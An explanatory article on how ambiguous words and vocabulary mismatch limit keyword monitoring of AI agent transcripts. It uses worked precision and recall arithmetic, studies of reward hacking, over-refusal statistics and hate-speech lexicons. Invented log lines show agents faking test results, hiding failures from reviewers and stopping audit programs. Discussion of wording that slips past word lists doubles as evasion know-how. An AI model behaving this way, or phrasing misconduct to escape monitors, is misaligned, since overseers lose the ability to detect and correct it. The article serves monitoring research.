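# How ambiguous words and private vocabulary undermine keyword monitoring of AI agent transcripts

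## How keyword monitoring of agent transcripts works and how its errors are counted

In keyword monitoring, a program searches the written record of what an AI agent did and flags any record that contains a word or pattern from a fixed list. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with little human help, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account. Agents sometimes misbehave, for example by faking a test result or using a password without permission. Keyword monitoring is meant to help developers and outside investigators find the runs in which this happened.

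Keyword monitoring makes errors because it matches the spelling of words, not the conduct its users care about. Engineers use violent-sounding words for routine work, an agent can describe cheating in mild language, and models sometimes coin terms or give old ones new meanings. How much harm these errors do depends on what the transcripts contain, how the matching works and how rare the misconduct is.

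### What a transcript contains

An agent transcript is the record of one run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* is a case study of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Each run began with a system message that set out the agent's role and a user message that gave the task. The model then wrote an assistant message with up to three fields: its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts), a plain-text commentary, and a tool call, such as a command to run. The tool's output came back as the next message, and this repeated until the run ended. Some developers do not release the chain of thought, so an investigator may have only the other fields to search.

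Software usually stores facts about the run alongside the messages. The institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, according to *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* by CAISI, the institute's American counterpart. Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* lists the stored fields, which include the model, the task, the score, the running time and any error that ended the run.

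In the case study, nine models each made ten attempts at 71 tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long. Many ran to more than 10,000 words, which would take over 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

### From a word list to a flag

To set up a keyword monitor, an analyst first writes a lexicon, which is a list of words and patterns to search for. Each entry is either a literal string or a regular expression, which matches a whole family of strings, such as all web addresses. The program standardizes the text, usually by converting it to lower case, and searches the messages for each entry. When it finds a match, it flags the transcript and records the location. A person, or a slower and more expensive program, then reads what it flagged.

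Inspect Scout has a ready-made function for keyword searches. By default, according to Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner*, it looks for literal strings, ignores case, and counts a match if any entry on the list occurs. It returns the number of matches, a reference to each matching message, and up to 50 characters of context on either side of the match. An analyst can also group entries under labels to get separate counts, for example one for "password" and "secret" and another for "error" and "failed". A whole-word setting stops "error" from matching "errorCode". Meridian Labs turns that setting on in an example that searches for profanity, including "hell". Without it, "hell" would match "shell", the program that runs typed commands, and the monitor would flag nearly every agent that mentioned one.

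The analyst also chooses which parts of the transcript to search. A search of every message will match words in the task instruction and in any file the agent opened. A search of the commentary alone can miss relevant text. In the UK institute's study, for example, one model typically wrote its refusals into the tool meant for submitting answers.

People put up with these complications because string matching is cheap, fast and deterministic. The same list run on the same transcripts always gives the same flags, and anyone can read the list and see why a transcript matched. Meridian Labs' *Examples* documentation describes keyword scanning as "dramatically cheaper" than having a language model read the transcripts, but says it produces more false positives. It suggests running the keyword scan first and passing the results to a language model. This saves money, but the language model can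 only remove false positives, not recover transcripts that the keyword scan missed.

Pattern matching is the right tool for some targets. Meridian Labs gives the example of the error "command not found", which a shell prints in a set format when an agent calls a program that is not installed. Such a string is a structural marker, meaning that a computer system, not the agent, determines its wording.

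Keyword searches can also detect refusals. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to know whether its models had failed tasks because they couldn't do them or because they had declined to try. It searched for the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and found it in 30% of one model's transcripts and 10% of another's. The institute regarded this as decisive evidence of refusals, which was reasonable because the models were repeating a stock sentence almost word for word.

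A similar search worked less well in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK institute, CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and elsewhere. Its worked example looks for refusals by searching assistant messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that models worded refusals in varied ways, especially across model generations, and that some plain refusals contained no obvious keyword. They then built a scanner that uses a language model.

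There are three common alternatives to a word list. A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled text to decide whether a passage belongs to a category. A language-model monitor is a language model instructed to read a transcript and judge it. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

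### Alarming words and alarming conduct

Four invented log lines separate what an agent writes from what it does. Suppose the lexicon contains "kill" and "hide".

| Log line | Alarming wording? | Alarming conduct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill the orphaned child process and retry" | Yes | No | False alarm |
| "I will hide this failure from the reviewer" | Yes | Yes | Correct flag |
| "The scoreboard only counts green, so green it is" (written while faking a test result) | No | Yes | Miss |
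| "All tests pass; pushing the branch" | No | No | Correctly left alone |

An orphaned child process is a program still running after the program that started it has ended, and stopping it is routine. An analyst who found the third line could add "green" to the list, but testing software often marks passed tests in green, so the new entry would also match many honest runs. It would still miss an agent that faked a result and described it in other words.

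### Precision, recall and the base rate

Three quantities describe how well a monitor does. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain what the searcher is looking for. Recall is the share of transcripts containing it that the monitor flags. The base rate, which people tend to forget, is the share of all transcripts that contain it.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain misconduct. Its word list matches 60 of those 100, but it also matches 2% of the rest, or 19,998 transcripts that contain no misconduct.

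| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 19,998 | 20,058 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 979,902 | 979,942 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 60%. Precision is 60 out of 20,058, or 0.3%, so reviewers will open about 333 false positives for every true positive. Reading all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours. The list classifies 98% of all transcripts correctly, but overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

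The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to agent monitoring, is

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent transcripts that the monitor flags. When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Improving recall therefore does little for precision: a list that caught all 100 cases, with the same 2% of false matches, would still have a precision of only 0.5%. Halving the false matches instead would raise it to 0.6%. For half the flags to be right at 60% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about six in 100,000.

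The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If a detector catches every trace and gives a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it gives a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all the alarms. Axelsson also noted that making a pattern more general, so that it catches more variants of an attack, makes it more likely to match harmless activity.

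Recent detectors for AI agents are more elaborate than word lists but have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested several that look for hijacked agents, which an outsider has redirected by planting instructions in something they read. One scored 0.879 on a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacked runs above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 2% of runs attacked, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. When only the mix of harmless runs changed, its precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A word list's precision must also depend on that mix. A list containing "kill" will have a much higher false-positive rate at a company whose agents administer servers than at one whose agents answer customer mail.

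Published test results can hide all of this. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The word list above would have a precision of 97% on a test set that was half misconduct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that its detectors of failed agent runs had a precision of 0.97 or more on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. By the paper's calculation, the precision of its combined detector would drop to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and to 0.06 if 1% did.

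*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting a monitor's threshold using harmless traffic, because the false-positive rate measured there doesn't depend on how rare misuse is. When misconduct is very rare, a word list's false-positive rate is easy to estimate without labelling any transcripts, because it is almost exactly the share of everyday transcripts that the list flags.

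Measuring precision requires reading only the flagged transcripts. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it ran a language-model monitor over 385 runs to look for reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating on the task. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them, a precision of 52%. Cheating was fairly common in those runs, at roughly 4%. METR also used a monitor to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a smaller set of transcripts. All seven transcripts that monitor flagged were false alarms.

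Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are in transcripts that nobody reviewed. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling both flagged and unflagged transcripts, which works when the target is common. In the million-transcript example, however, the 40 missed cases are spread over 979,942 unflagged transcripts, or about one in 24,500. A reviewer who read a random thousand of these would have only a 4% chance of finding a missed case.

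One way round this is to start from known cases. METR tested its reward-hacking monitor on examples it had already collected from other models, and the monitor caught 95% of them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared judges' assessments of 467 episodes in which agents had cheated on a task with a keyword flag meant to detect when agents admitted the cheating to the user. The flag undercounted the admissions. In their reasoning, only 34% of the cheating agents called their approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, although 97% recognised the conflict between the test they were gaming and what the task specified.

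Another way to measure recall is to construct test transcripts that contain harmful actions, known as synthetic attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their internal monitoring this way. At each company, language-model monitors review transcripts of the agents it runs internally, and people check what the monitors flag. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those transcripts reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a transcript that an earlier stage flagged. GovAI adds that such figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. For a word list, they have to resemble real ones in vocabulary too. If the person who writes the test transcripts has the same words in mind as the person who wrote the list, the measured recall will be too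 high.

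## Words with several meanings and the false alarms they cause

"Kill" set off a false alarm in the invented log lines above because it has a technical meaning as well as a violent one. Linguists call it polysemy when one word has several related meanings, as "kill" does, and homonymy when unrelated words share a spelling, as with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. A program that compares strings treats the two alike, so "polysemy" covers both here.

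How often a word has each of its meanings depends on the register, the variety of language used in a particular setting or trade. In system administration, "kill" nearly always means to stop a program, but it rarely means that in a conversation about a crime novel.

Negation and mention also cause false matches, even though the word keeps its alarming meaning. An agent that writes "I did not open the secret file" is denying the conduct the analyst is looking for. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) draws on a distinction from the philosophy of language between using a word to make a statement and mentioning it, which means quoting it or talking about it as a word. If a log includes the company rule "never inject commands into a production database", the log contains only a mention of injection, and nobody has injected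 anything.

Agent transcripts mention many things that the agent doesn't do, often in the instructions and files it reads. *Keyword Pollution*, a self-published post by the operator of a coding agent, gives a small example. The operator's software searched each session for keywords to select short pieces of advice for the agent, rather than to police its conduct. Advice about verifying external actions, such as posting a comment, came up in 66% of sessions, although most sessions involved no such action. The operator traced such matches to the system prompt and to documentation loaded in every session. One keyword, a command for looking up test results, matched because the agent's standing instructions gave it as an example.

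### Six words from agent logs

| Word | Routine meaning | Meaning that worries an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| kill | Stop a running program | Threaten violence, or stop a program that should keep running |
| inject | Hand a piece of software the components it needs | Smuggle commands into a database query or a prompt |
| poison | A "poison pill", a message that shuts down a worker program | Corrupt training data or stored web addresses |
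| attack | A technique named in a security report | An attempt to break into a system |
| dump | Copy a database to a file as a backup | Copy out passwords |
| secret | A stored password or key that software needs to run | Something the agent conceals, or a key it had no permission to use |

These words cause false alarms for different reasons. "Poison" has distinct meanings, and the neighbouring words usually make clear which one the writer intends. "Dump" is harder to judge because an agent that backs up a customer database and an agent that steals it may type exactly the same command, and the word means the same thing in both cases. The difference is whether the agent had permission, which can't be determined from the word's meaning. "Secret" has both problems. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, stored credentials are called "Secrets", so an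 agent that deploys software there will use the word routinely.

### How the mix of meanings sets precision

The chance that a match points to misconduct can be written as

P(bad | word, register) = Σ over senses of P(sense | word, register) × P(bad | sense)

For each meaning of an entry on the list, the analyst multiplies the share of the entry's uses in the register that have that meaning by the share of those uses that are part of misconduct. The sum of these products is the entry's precision, counted by use instead of by transcript.

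Suppose a company's agent logs contain 10,000 uses of "kill", of which 9,995 are technical and five are violent. Ten of the technical uses are misconduct, because the agent stopped a program it had orders to leave alone. Four of the five violent uses are misconduct too, say threats in an email that the agent drafted. Then

P(bad) = (0.9995 × 0.001) + (0.0005 × 0.8) = 0.0014

or 14 uses in 10,000.

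Suppose the company first tuned its list on a chat service, where 20% of the uses of "kill" were violent. If each meaning has the same chance of misconduct as it does in the agent logs, the sum for chat is (0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.16. A match on "kill" therefore indicates misconduct about one time in six on chat, compared with about one time in 700 on agent logs. The rate drops only because the technical meaning makes up a larger share of uses in agent logs, so more testing on chat would not have revealed the problem.

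The example also shows the limits of sorting words by meaning. Ten of the 14 bad uses were technical, so a program that identified every meaning perfectly and discarded the technical uses would also discard most of the misconduct.

The formula assumes that a given meaning is equally suspicious everywhere, and often it isn't. Copying a database is routine for a backup agent but alarming for an agent that answers customer mail. In such cases, the analyst has to replace P(bad | sense) with P(bad | sense, register) and estimate it separately for each kind of agent, so even less of what the analyst learned from chat carries over.

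### What a hate-speech word list caught

Content moderators ran into this problem years before anyone had agent logs to search. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues measured it on Twitter in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). They took a lexicon from Hatebase, a website where people list words and phrases they consider hate speech, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had tweeted at least one of its terms. From those users' 85.4 million tweets, they drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid workers read each tweet and were told to judge the context as well as the words. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets.

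| Label | Share by majority | Share by unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive, but not hate speech | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

(The published majority shares add up to slightly less than 100%.)

Later papers tend to shorten this finding. Srba, Lenzini and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, report that annotators considered only a small percentage of the matched tweets to be hate speech. That is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the rest were innocent, when most of them were offensive. The list had a precision of 5% for hate speech and about 81% for language that was either hateful or offensive.

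Words with more than one meaning therefore explain only a minority of the false alarms. The "neither" group included tweets that matched on "charlie" and "bird", which are on the Hatebase list although people rarely use them hatefully. Far more often, the word was as rude as its place on the list suggested, but the tweet didn't meet the researchers' definition of hate speech. An agent monitor can go wrong in the same way. The keyword "workaround" might reliably flag agents that got past an obstacle, but few of them would have broken a rule to do it.

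The human labels also contain errors. The workers labelled one tweet as hate speech because, Davidson and colleagues suspected, they had skimmed it and reacted to the word "Redskins". The tweet's author had mentioned the slur to condemn it, asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name.

They advise anyone who must use a lexicon to prefer a small, precise one to a large one with higher recall. This advice suits a platform that deletes posts, since each false alarm wrongly removes someone's post, but it is much less suitable for an investigator looking for a single serious incident.

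### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them as a term of pride or friendship. The friendly and hostile uses can then look identical, so reclaimed slurs are very hard to classify for any monitor that has only the text.

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, ran a contest in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed uses. The data were 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English containing terms related to LGBTQ people, each labelled by five annotators. The best text-only systems scored 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

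Counts for individual words help explain why Italian was easier. In the Italian test set, 43 of the 148 posts with the homophobic slur "frocio" or its plural used it in a reclaimed sense, compared with 12 of the 15 posts with the feminine "frocia" or its plural. The respelling "forcio" appeared only in reclaimed uses. The exact form of the word was therefore a strong clue to whether a use was reclaimed. Analysts usually cover variants with one pattern that matches "froci" plus any ending, which discards some of this information.

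English offered fewer such clues, and the contest's annotators agreed less about the English posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.60 for Italian and 0.16 for English. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low agreement even among members of the affected communities. When 21 of them labelled 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur.

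Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then compared the majority labels for those posts with the decisions of eight language models, four of them built for moderation, and of Perspective API, an older, widely used moderation tool. Agreement ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 on a similar scale. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but it was built to screen requests to chatbots. The models mostly date from 2024 and the labels were shaky, so the scores do not establish how well the best current systems would perform. But the annotators had also judged each post as if its author belonged to the group, and a moderation system usually cannot know whether that is true. Reading the whole post doesn't help if the deciding fact is outside it. In an agent transcript, permission is often such a fact, because someone granted or withheld it in a conversation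 that the log does not include.

### Models that refuse safe requests

Language models can themselves react to alarming words and refuse safe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use similar words to unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on the 25 prompts in which only the setting made the words harmless, such as a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft, and fully refused 24 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and partly refused 2%.

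Their explanation is "lexical overfitting". If "killing" appears mainly in harmful requests during safety training, a model can learn to refuse requests because they contain that word. The researchers couldn't check this because the training data were not public. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) later made the idea more specific by defining a trigger as the harmless wording left in a harmful training example once the explicitly harmful words are removed. It found that the benign requests a model rejects lie closer to these triggers in its internal representations than the benign requests it accepts.

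Röttger and colleagues also counted refusals with a keyword search for answers that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The search marked 13.2% of GPT-4's answers to the safe prompts as refusals, while human readers marked 8.4%. One false alarm was an answer about disposing of a dead pet, which began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". On the unsafe prompts, the search could also miss many refusals. For one Mistral model, it marked 7.5% of answers as refusals, while the readers found full or partial refusals in 36%.

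Newer models still refuse harmless prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Refusal rates on borderline but harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests, so models that refused more harmless prompts were not reliably safer. Commercial models also vary widely. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, although those rates alone don't show whether the wording or the subject caused the refusals.

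*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined wording more directly, using 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had made to language models while defending computer networks in a competition. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused requests more often when students said they had authorisation (21.8%, compared with 11.6% of the rest).

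The paper's data cast doubt on its conclusion that vocabulary causes refusals. The words were not assigned at random, and a student who writes "payload" is probably asking for a different kind of help from one who doesn't. The presence of attack terms and claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.57 against a chance score of 0.5. A numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83. The models dated from 2024.

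In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced a single word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. Individual words therefore affect refusals, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models and also depends on the surrounding text. In one model, "bomb" was more alarming than 97% of the vocabulary when added to borderline prompts, but more alarming than only 70% when added to plainly innocent ones.

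A common plan is to use a language model to filter out a word list's false alarms. The model will identify many of them, but it may be sensitive to some of the same words.

### Exception rules and context windows

The obvious repair is to keep an entry and add exceptions to it. A typical rule tells the program to ignore "kill" if "process" occurs within five words. The stretch of text that the rule examines around the match is its context window. (The same phrase also means the amount of text a language model can take in at once, which is polysemy again.)

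Each of these rules identifies harmless text by its wording, so it also clears any misconduct worded the same way. The lines below are invented.

| Exception | Harmless line it clears | Misconduct it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore "kill" near "process" | "Kill the orphaned child process" | "Kill the logging process first" |
| Ignore a listed word up to six words after "not" | "I did not read the secret" | "Do not mention that I read the secret" |
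| Ignore words in quotation marks | The policy forbids "prompt injection" | Message sent to second agent: "inject the query now" |
| Ignore the output of tools | A manual page that explains memory dumps | "Password dump complete, 4,000 rows" |
| Ignore "attack" near "authorised" | "Starting the authorised attack simulation" | The same line, from an agent that nobody authorised |

The counts for "kill" show how an exception can improve precision while hiding most of the misconduct. Suppose the rule about "process" clears all 9,995 technical uses. Four of the five remaining flags are correct, so precision rises from 0.14% to 80%. But the rule also hides ten of the 14 cases of misconduct, so recall for misconduct involving the word drops from 100% to 29%.

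An exception that suppresses a share h of the harmless matches and a share m of the bad ones multiplies the ratio of true to false flags by (1 − m) / (1 − h) and recall by (1 − m). Precision improves whenever h is larger than m, no matter how large m is. An analyst who watches only precision will therefore approve an exception that hides nearly all the bad matches, provided it hides an even larger share of the harmless ones.

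A more careful rule might ignore "kill" only when the log shows that the agent itself had started the program. If this removed 9,000 harmless uses and no harmful ones, 1,000 flags would remain, 14 of them correct. Precision would rise tenfold to 1.4%, but reviewers would still face about 70 false alarms for each real case. This rule can still miss a real case, because an agent may start an audit program on instructions and later shut it down to avoid being recorded.

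Rules for spotting quotations depend on quotation marks, which people often leave out in informal writing. Gligorić and colleagues studied replies that challenge hateful or false posts. On average, the replies shared a run of 3.44 consecutive words with the post they answered, which is more than enough to trigger a keyword match. Language models of the time also struggled. GPT-4 mistook mentioning the words for using them in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

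A wider window supplies more evidence, but it also gives irrelevant words more chances to trigger an exception. In a comparable case, the contest on reclaimed slurs, teams could enter a second round in which their systems also received the author's profile. Ferrando and colleagues report that more than half of the systems entered in both rounds scored lower with the profiles, and that the largest gain was about 0.03. Two teams blamed noise from profiles that contained only generic text, such as "Music lover".

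Chance and Chang added a statement to the plain-English hate-speech policy given to Google's ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average estimated probability that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 because it had been flagging too many of them. The model became more lenient but no better at telling the two uses apart, and the leniency makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

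Using a trained system to decide which matches to exempt carries the same risk. In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) describe an entry to the contest that had a precision of about 0.30 on the English posts it labelled as reclaimed. If a moderator exempted every post with that label, about seven in ten exemptions would be mistaken, though not all of those posts would be hateful.

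Analysts can also lengthen the keywords. In a second post, *The Silent Killer Isn't Silence — It's Noise*, the coding-agent operator counted 1,065 false matches in 30 days for "uv run", a command that starts Python programs. The operator estimated that removing or tightening nine keywords eliminated about 2,300 false matches a month. But a day earlier, the operator had been loosening keywords, because 39% of the pieces of advice had never appeared; their keywords were too specific to match anything.

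Misses caused by exceptions are easier to measure than other misses because the program can record every match it suppresses. In the "kill" example, ten of the 9,995 suppressed matches are bad uses, and a reviewer who read a random thousand would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, reading a thousand that the list had never matched gave only a 4% chance.

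## Different words for the same thing and how much a list misses

A keyword list misses transcripts that describe the conduct only in words the analyst didn't think to include. Information scientists call this vocabulary mismatch, where the searcher and the writer use different words for the same thing. An analyst looking for agents that destroyed records might search for "delete", "erase" and "wipe", and miss an agent that wrote "I cleared out the old entries".

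Every word in that sentence has its ordinary meaning, and anyone who read it would understand what the agent had done. With private vocabulary, a model or a group uses words in a sense that outsiders don't know. If the agent had called the deletion "gardening", a person could read the whole transcript and still miss it. Readers can recognize what a search missed because of vocabulary mismatch, so researchers can measure those misses by having people read some of the text the search didn't return.

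### How often two people choose the same word

In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people had less than a 20% chance of favouring the same term. The same researchers had published similar results in 1983. According to a summary by the blogger Patrick Durusau, random pairs of people used the same word only 10 to 20% of the time when naming things that included text-editing operations, common objects, categories of swap-and-sale advertisements and recipes.

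The practical concern of Furnas and colleagues was software that responds only to the right word. They calculated that if a designer picks one favourite word for a command, new users will fail to guess it 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

That failure rate follows from the low agreement. If people use wording i a share pᵢ of the time, the chance that two of them agree is

P(agree) = Σ pᵢ²

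A designer who relies on intuition is one more person picking a word, so on average the designer's word matches a user's with probability P(agree). Collecting data first and picking the most common word does better, but P(agree) is the sum of the squares of every word's share, so the most common word's share can't exceed the square root of P(agree). When P(agree) is 20%, the best single word covers at most 45% of uses.

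To fix this, they proposed accepting many alternative words for each object. In a passage that Durusau quotes, they report that rich lists of alternatives improved success rates by a factor of three to five. A lexicon for misconduct is a list of this kind, but adding entries to it has a bigger downside, because each one also matches harmless text.

These studies measured people who chose words independently. Runs of a single model may vary less in their wording, as the stock refusals in the UK institute's transcripts suggest, so the percentages may not apply to agent logs.

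### What the lawyers missed

The best-known measurement of keyword search on real documents is in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). Blair and Maron tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. They used just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a company had collected to defend itself in a lawsuit. According to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), the suit was over the construction of the San Francisco area's rapid transit system, and $237 million was at stake.

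Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into searches. The lawyers graded the documents that came back and could ask for as many revised searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents in the collection. That second share, called recall, ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% for individual requests.

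The lawyers couldn't easily notice what they were missing, because they saw only what the searches retrieved, and most of it was useful. Blair uses the information scientist Don Swanson's term for this mistake, the "fallacy of abundance," in which finding plenty of material on a subject creates the impression that little remains hidden. An investigator whose word list turns up dozens of real incidents could easily make the same mistake.

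The missed documents used wordings such as these:

| Search term | Wordings in relevant documents that the search missed |
|---|---|
| "accident" | "event", "incident", "situation", "problem", "difficulty" |
| "steel quantity" | Counts of "girders", "beams" and "frames" |
| "trap correction" | "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method", "air truck" |
| "gauge" | "guage", "gage" |

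The first row is a simple case of vocabulary mismatch. The third is close to private vocabulary, because "air truck" was a name for the trap correction system in documents about its tests in another city, and an outsider could hardly have guessed it. The evaluators found these names by following each one to the next. They searched for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the original search used three key terms, and the evaluators later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents.

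People's words for the accident also depended on their part in it. Critics called it an "accident", while those who were personally involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation". Some documents didn't name it at all. The minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". Agent logs can have the same problem because the agent that misbehaved usually writes most of the transcript. Agents may not be embarrassed as people are, but a search still fails when they cheat without calling it cheating, as most did in the study of 467 episodes.

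To estimate recall, the evaluators had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the collection were relevant, so a random sample would have had to be enormous. Instead, they sampled groups of documents that seemed likely to include missed ones. Blair explains that if a search had required terms A, B, C and D, they looked at documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then at those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. A search with n terms has 2ⁿ − 2 such groups. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that their searches had not retrieved these documents.

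Apart from sampling error, this procedure can only overestimate recall, because it doesn't count relevant documents outside the sampled groups. Blair points out that, as a result, the less effort evaluators put into finding missed documents, the better the system appears to perform. IBM had said that its internal studies found recall of 80 to 90%.

### Is 20% normal?

Salton (1986) made the main criticism of the study in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*. Blair and Maron had argued that human indexing was better than full-text search when users need high recall, but they had not tested an indexed system for comparison. Salton also argued that 20% recall with about 75% precision was typical of narrow searches, and that a searcher who wanted higher recall could broaden the search and accept more irrelevant documents.

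Salton's evidence came partly from Medlars, a medical literature service whose human indexers gave each article standard subject headings. An earlier evaluation of Medlars covered about 300 queries on more than 700,000 articles. Narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, much like the lawyers' searches. Average searches had 58% recall and 50% precision, and broad ones had 89% recall and 20% precision. In a separate test on 44,000 aerospace documents, searching the text of titles and abstracts had 78% recall, compared with 56% for human indexing.

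Salton was right that the STAIRS study gave no grounds for preferring human indexers, but his criticism does not account for the gap between the searchers' actual recall of 20% and the 75% they believed they had achieved. Searchers who overestimate recall this much will stop searching, even though they might have continued with a broader search if they had known the true figure.

The Medlars figures also show that rarity alone doesn't make a search useless. They imply that only about 150 articles, or roughly 0.02% of the collection, were relevant to a typical query, yet the broad searches had a precision of 20%. But Medlars searches could use headings that a person had chosen after examining each article, and agent logs normally have nothing comparable.

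Another reason not to treat 20% as a forecast for keyword monitors is that the lawyers' searches often required four or five terms to occur together, because single words could match more than 10,000 documents. In Blair and Maron's example of how quickly this reduces recall, the searcher thinks of each of five useful terms with probability 0.7, and each term occurs in a relevant document with probability 0.7. If all these events are independent, a search that requires all five terms finds 0.7¹⁰ of the relevant documents, or less than 3%. A keyword monitor normally flags a transcript when any entry matches, so with the same numbers it would find 1 − (1 − 0.49)⁵, or about 97%. That figure is far too optimistic, because a writer who avoids one blunt word is likely to avoid the others. Still, it shows that some of the lawyers' losses came from combining terms. An analyst who reduces a keyword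 monitor's flags by requiring a second word nearby will miss relevant transcripts for the same reason.

Later tests on a much larger collection produced a similar average. In 2006, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began a Legal Track using 6.9 million documents from litigation against tobacco companies. For each request in an invented lawsuit, lawyers playing the two sides negotiated a search query, and volunteers, mostly law students, judged samples for relevance. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) reports that the final queries found 24% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 22% the year before. The share found for individual requests ranged from 0.1% to 88%.

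The negotiations also show what broadening a query achieves. These are averages over 26 requests:

| Query | Documents matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
| First compromise | 93,190 | 24% | 33% |
| Final query | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

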